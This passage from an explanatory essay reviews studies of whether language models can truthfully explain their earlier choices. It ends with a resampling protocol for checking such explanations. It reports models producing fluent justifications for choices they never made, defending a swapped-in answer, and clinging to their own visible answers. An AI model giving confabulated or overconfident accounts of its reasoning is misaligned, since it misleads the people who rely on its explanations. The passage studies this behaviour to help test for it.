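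A model can pass this test by rereading the conversation to find its earlier choice, as any other reader could. Passing therefore doesn't show that the model can identify why it made that choice.

The models accepted the false claim more often when their preference was "weak", which Wu defined as picking the reply that human labellers had rejected. This is a poor measure of how close the choice was, because the people in Wu's own experiment agreed with those labels only 56.1% of the time. Repeating each comparison would have given a better measure.

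For a close choice, a tester could also edit the conversation, replacing "Marsh" with "Doyle" before asking why. If the original reply was only a name, the edited conversation would be identical to one in which the model had actually chosen Doyle. The model would have no way to detect the edit, so the tester should expect a fluent defence of Doyle.

### Secret choices

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to report an earlier choice that they could not have made. Each model saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The researcher supplied that reply and the answers to several questions about the secret option, then asked the model which option it had chosen.

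The models' answers were spread across the ten options. Every run was identical up to the final question, so no run could already have contained a hidden choice that differed from the others.

In other versions of the game, something had fixed the choice before the question:

| What happened before the question | What the model reported |
|---|---|
| The prompt only told it to choose secretly | Answers spread across the ten options |
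| The prompt said that its secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with a probability of about 99.9% |
| The software sampled an option and added it to the conversation | That option, in about 99% of cases |
| The prompt gave the secret choice and a reason for it | The reason from the prompt |

After sampling fixed the choice, the model's explanations matched whichever option had come up. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for treating such a later explanation as proof that the choice or the reason already existed.

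The last row is the control for the explanations, which tests whether the models can report a reason for a secret choice when they have one. The prompt said that the model had chosen option 8 because it was even-numbered, and the model gave that reason when asked. The models could therefore repeat an available reason. When sampling alone had fixed the choice, there was no such reason, but they still produced an explanation.

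The model had to write a sentence beginning "I chose index N because", with the option's number in place of N, so that its explanations could be scored automatically. Matching that number shows that the explanation was about the right option, but doesn't measure how convincing or consistent the reasons were. The paper also gives no percentages for the explanations.

The control also tests only whether the model can repeat a reason, because the prompt supplied the reason as text. The model had never chosen option 8. A model that still has its argument about technical skill in context may quote it just as accurately, but the charity would still need to resample to learn whether that argument led the model to choose Marsh.

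### Attachment to an earlier answer

Seeing its own answer also makes a model more confident in it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave models questions such as whether a town's latitude was 16.8 or 25.3. They then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The second message also contained advice that the researchers had invented and attributed to another model. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

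Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its mind much less often when it could see its first answer. The difference disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model of similar size:

| Source of the first answer, as the model understood it | Answer hidden | Answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 32.5% changed | 13.1% changed |
| Another model | 31.3% changed | 33.2% changed |

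These are averages over all three kinds of advice. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma switched in 85.0% of cases with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the advice was blank, Gemma never switched with the answer visible, and the averages imply that it switched about one time in eight with the answer hidden.

Gemma did more than copy the answer it saw. In a separate task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of those cases, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this attachment to its own answers to a drive for self-consistency. It is hard to justify as a use of evidence, because a model gets no new information from seeing its own answer, but might get some from seeing another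 model's. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same attachment.

These questions had right answers, so the effect may differ for preferences. But if it does apply to them, a model that explains its choice of Marsh will be more certain about Marsh than it was when it chose. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation would then make a near tie look like a clear preference. The charity could hide the first answer or attribute it to another assistant, though the study didn't test whether that makes the model's *explanations* more accurate.

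### What a truthful later answer could say

If a model answered only "Marsh" in a near tie, a truthful explanation afterwards might be "Marsh has more accounting experience and Doyle knows the sector. Both were defensible, and another run might differ." These reasons may meet the contention standard, and the explanation doesn't claim to meet the contrast standard. If the model still has access to its earlier reasoning, it could add that it began with technical skill, and that a run beginning with sector knowledge would probably have ended with Doyle. A tester could check that prediction by resampling.

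"Another run might differ" is true of almost any sampled answer, so the charity needs a number that it can check:

1. After the model answers, ask how many of 100 new runs would name Marsh.
2. Send the original question 100 times, each in a new conversation, and count the names.
3. Repeat step 1 after several runs that ended with Marsh and several that ended with Doyle.
4. Do the same for questions on which the model nearly always gives the same answer.

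If 52 of the 100 runs name Marsh, an estimate of 80 would be wrong, but an estimate of 60 would be within the margin of error. The third step tests whether the model's estimate shifts toward the name it has just written. An accurate estimate for Marsh should be about the same after either name. If the model estimates 80 after choosing Marsh and 25 after choosing Doyle, at least one estimate is badly wrong, and the charity can see this without running the question again.

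The fourth step detects a model that describes every choice as close. Suppose half of the test questions are close, and the model outputs "it was close" after 90% of those and 85% of the settled ones. That output would raise the probability that a choice was close from 50% to only 51% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85)). If the model gave it after only 10% of the settled ones, the probability would rise to 90%. Models did poorly when Zeng and colleagues asked them to estimate the gap between their two most likely answers, so the charity shouldn't assume that an explanation is accurate because it describes the choice as close.
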